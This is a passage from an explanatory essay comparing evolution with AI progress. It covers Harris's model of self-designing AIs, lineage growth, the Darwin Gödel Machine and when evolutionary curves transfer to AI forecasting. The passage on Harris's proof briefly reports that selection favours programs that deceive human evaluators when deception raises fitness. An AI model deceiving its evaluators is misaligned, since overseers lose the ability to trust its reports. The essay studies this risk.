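In early 2025, Byrnes thought no publicly available AI model could yet generate, select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. Models could identify a mistake during a conversation, but the correction did not permanently change the model. An AI that could do all three might move far beyond existing human knowledge, much as people moved beyond chimpanzees. On this view, the human precedent remains relevant even though AI is already trained on human writing.

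Pope's argument also requires more certainty about human history than we have. Many young animals learn by copying their parents, so the inheritance of learned behaviour is much older than humans. Fire, language or closer cooperation may have made such learning more valuable rather than making it possible. If Pope has identified the right cause, the human jump is weak evidence about AI. But humans may instead have jumped ahead by gaining some other ability that their ancestors lacked. AI could lack that ability too, and its progress might jump when developers supplied it.

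### Selection when AIs design their successors

Mutations are usually small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI that designs its successor may produce one very different from itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore replaces random mutation with a tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people choose to give its descendants.

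The biologist Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that without mutation, selection cannot lower average fitness, but this result does not carry over to the AI model. In Harris's version of the result, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean rises by 0.17. Mutation adds the average difference between offspring and parents, which is usually negative in biology but can have either sign and any size in the AI model. Average fitness falls if successors are worse than their parents, on average, by more than selection adds, which is 0.17 in this example.

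Selection still favours the lineages that grow fastest in the long run. Harris measures long-run growth with a "lineage exponent", the factor by which a program's line of descendants grows in an average generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is twice as large as B's. After three, B's is larger, and after ten it makes up 95% of the total. In this model, the ability to design good successors eventually matters more than a program's own performance.

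Harris also proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. Locked copies preserve past gains when new designs are worse. The archive of earlier agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar effect. Without an upper limit, average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values at times, but a large share of the programs may have very low fitness.

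The proof establishes the level fitness eventually reaches, but not how long that takes. Improvements along the tree could shrink, stay the same size or grow, so the model is compatible with a slow or a fast takeoff. Fitness can also differ from capability. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, selection favours deception as well as capability. The model leaves out communication between AIs, and programs in it cannot change how they design successors in response to other AIs or to people.

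### What a transfer would require

To apply the shape of an evolutionary curve to AI, a forecaster needs evolution and AI research to match closely in five ways: the measure of progress, the effort behind it, the feedback, the source of new variants and the environment. The table compares the two most relevant biological records with AI research.

| Condition | Lenski's bacteria | Hominin brains | AI research |
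|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Growth relative to the ancestor | Brain volume | Efficiency and research ability |
| Effort | Nearly constant | Unknown, probably rising | Rising quickly |
| Feedback | Almost none | Brains did not redesign themselves | AI does a growing share of the research |
| Source of variation | Random mutation | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate design |
| Environment | Nearly constant | Changing food, climate and rivals | Changing chips, data and goals |

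Forecasters can correct for a difference in feedback if they know how much effort produced a curve, because they can calculate *r* and then add feedback of any assumed strength. A difference in what is measured is harder to correct, because no formula converts growth on glucose or brain volume into research ability. A changing environment also causes difficulty, since new goals can open up easy improvements that a curve measured under the old goals would not include.

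The change from random mutation to deliberate design may be the hardest to account for. The mutators had more mutations and the sexual yeast could combine theirs, but neither could foresee which changes would help. Researchers could study the effect of foresight by running two searches for better AI agents with the same tasks and computing power, one that changes the agents' programs at random and one in which an AI designs the changes. Zhang and colleagues' test of the Darwin Gödel Machine isolated the effect of feedback but not of foresight, because a language model designed the changes in both versions they compared.
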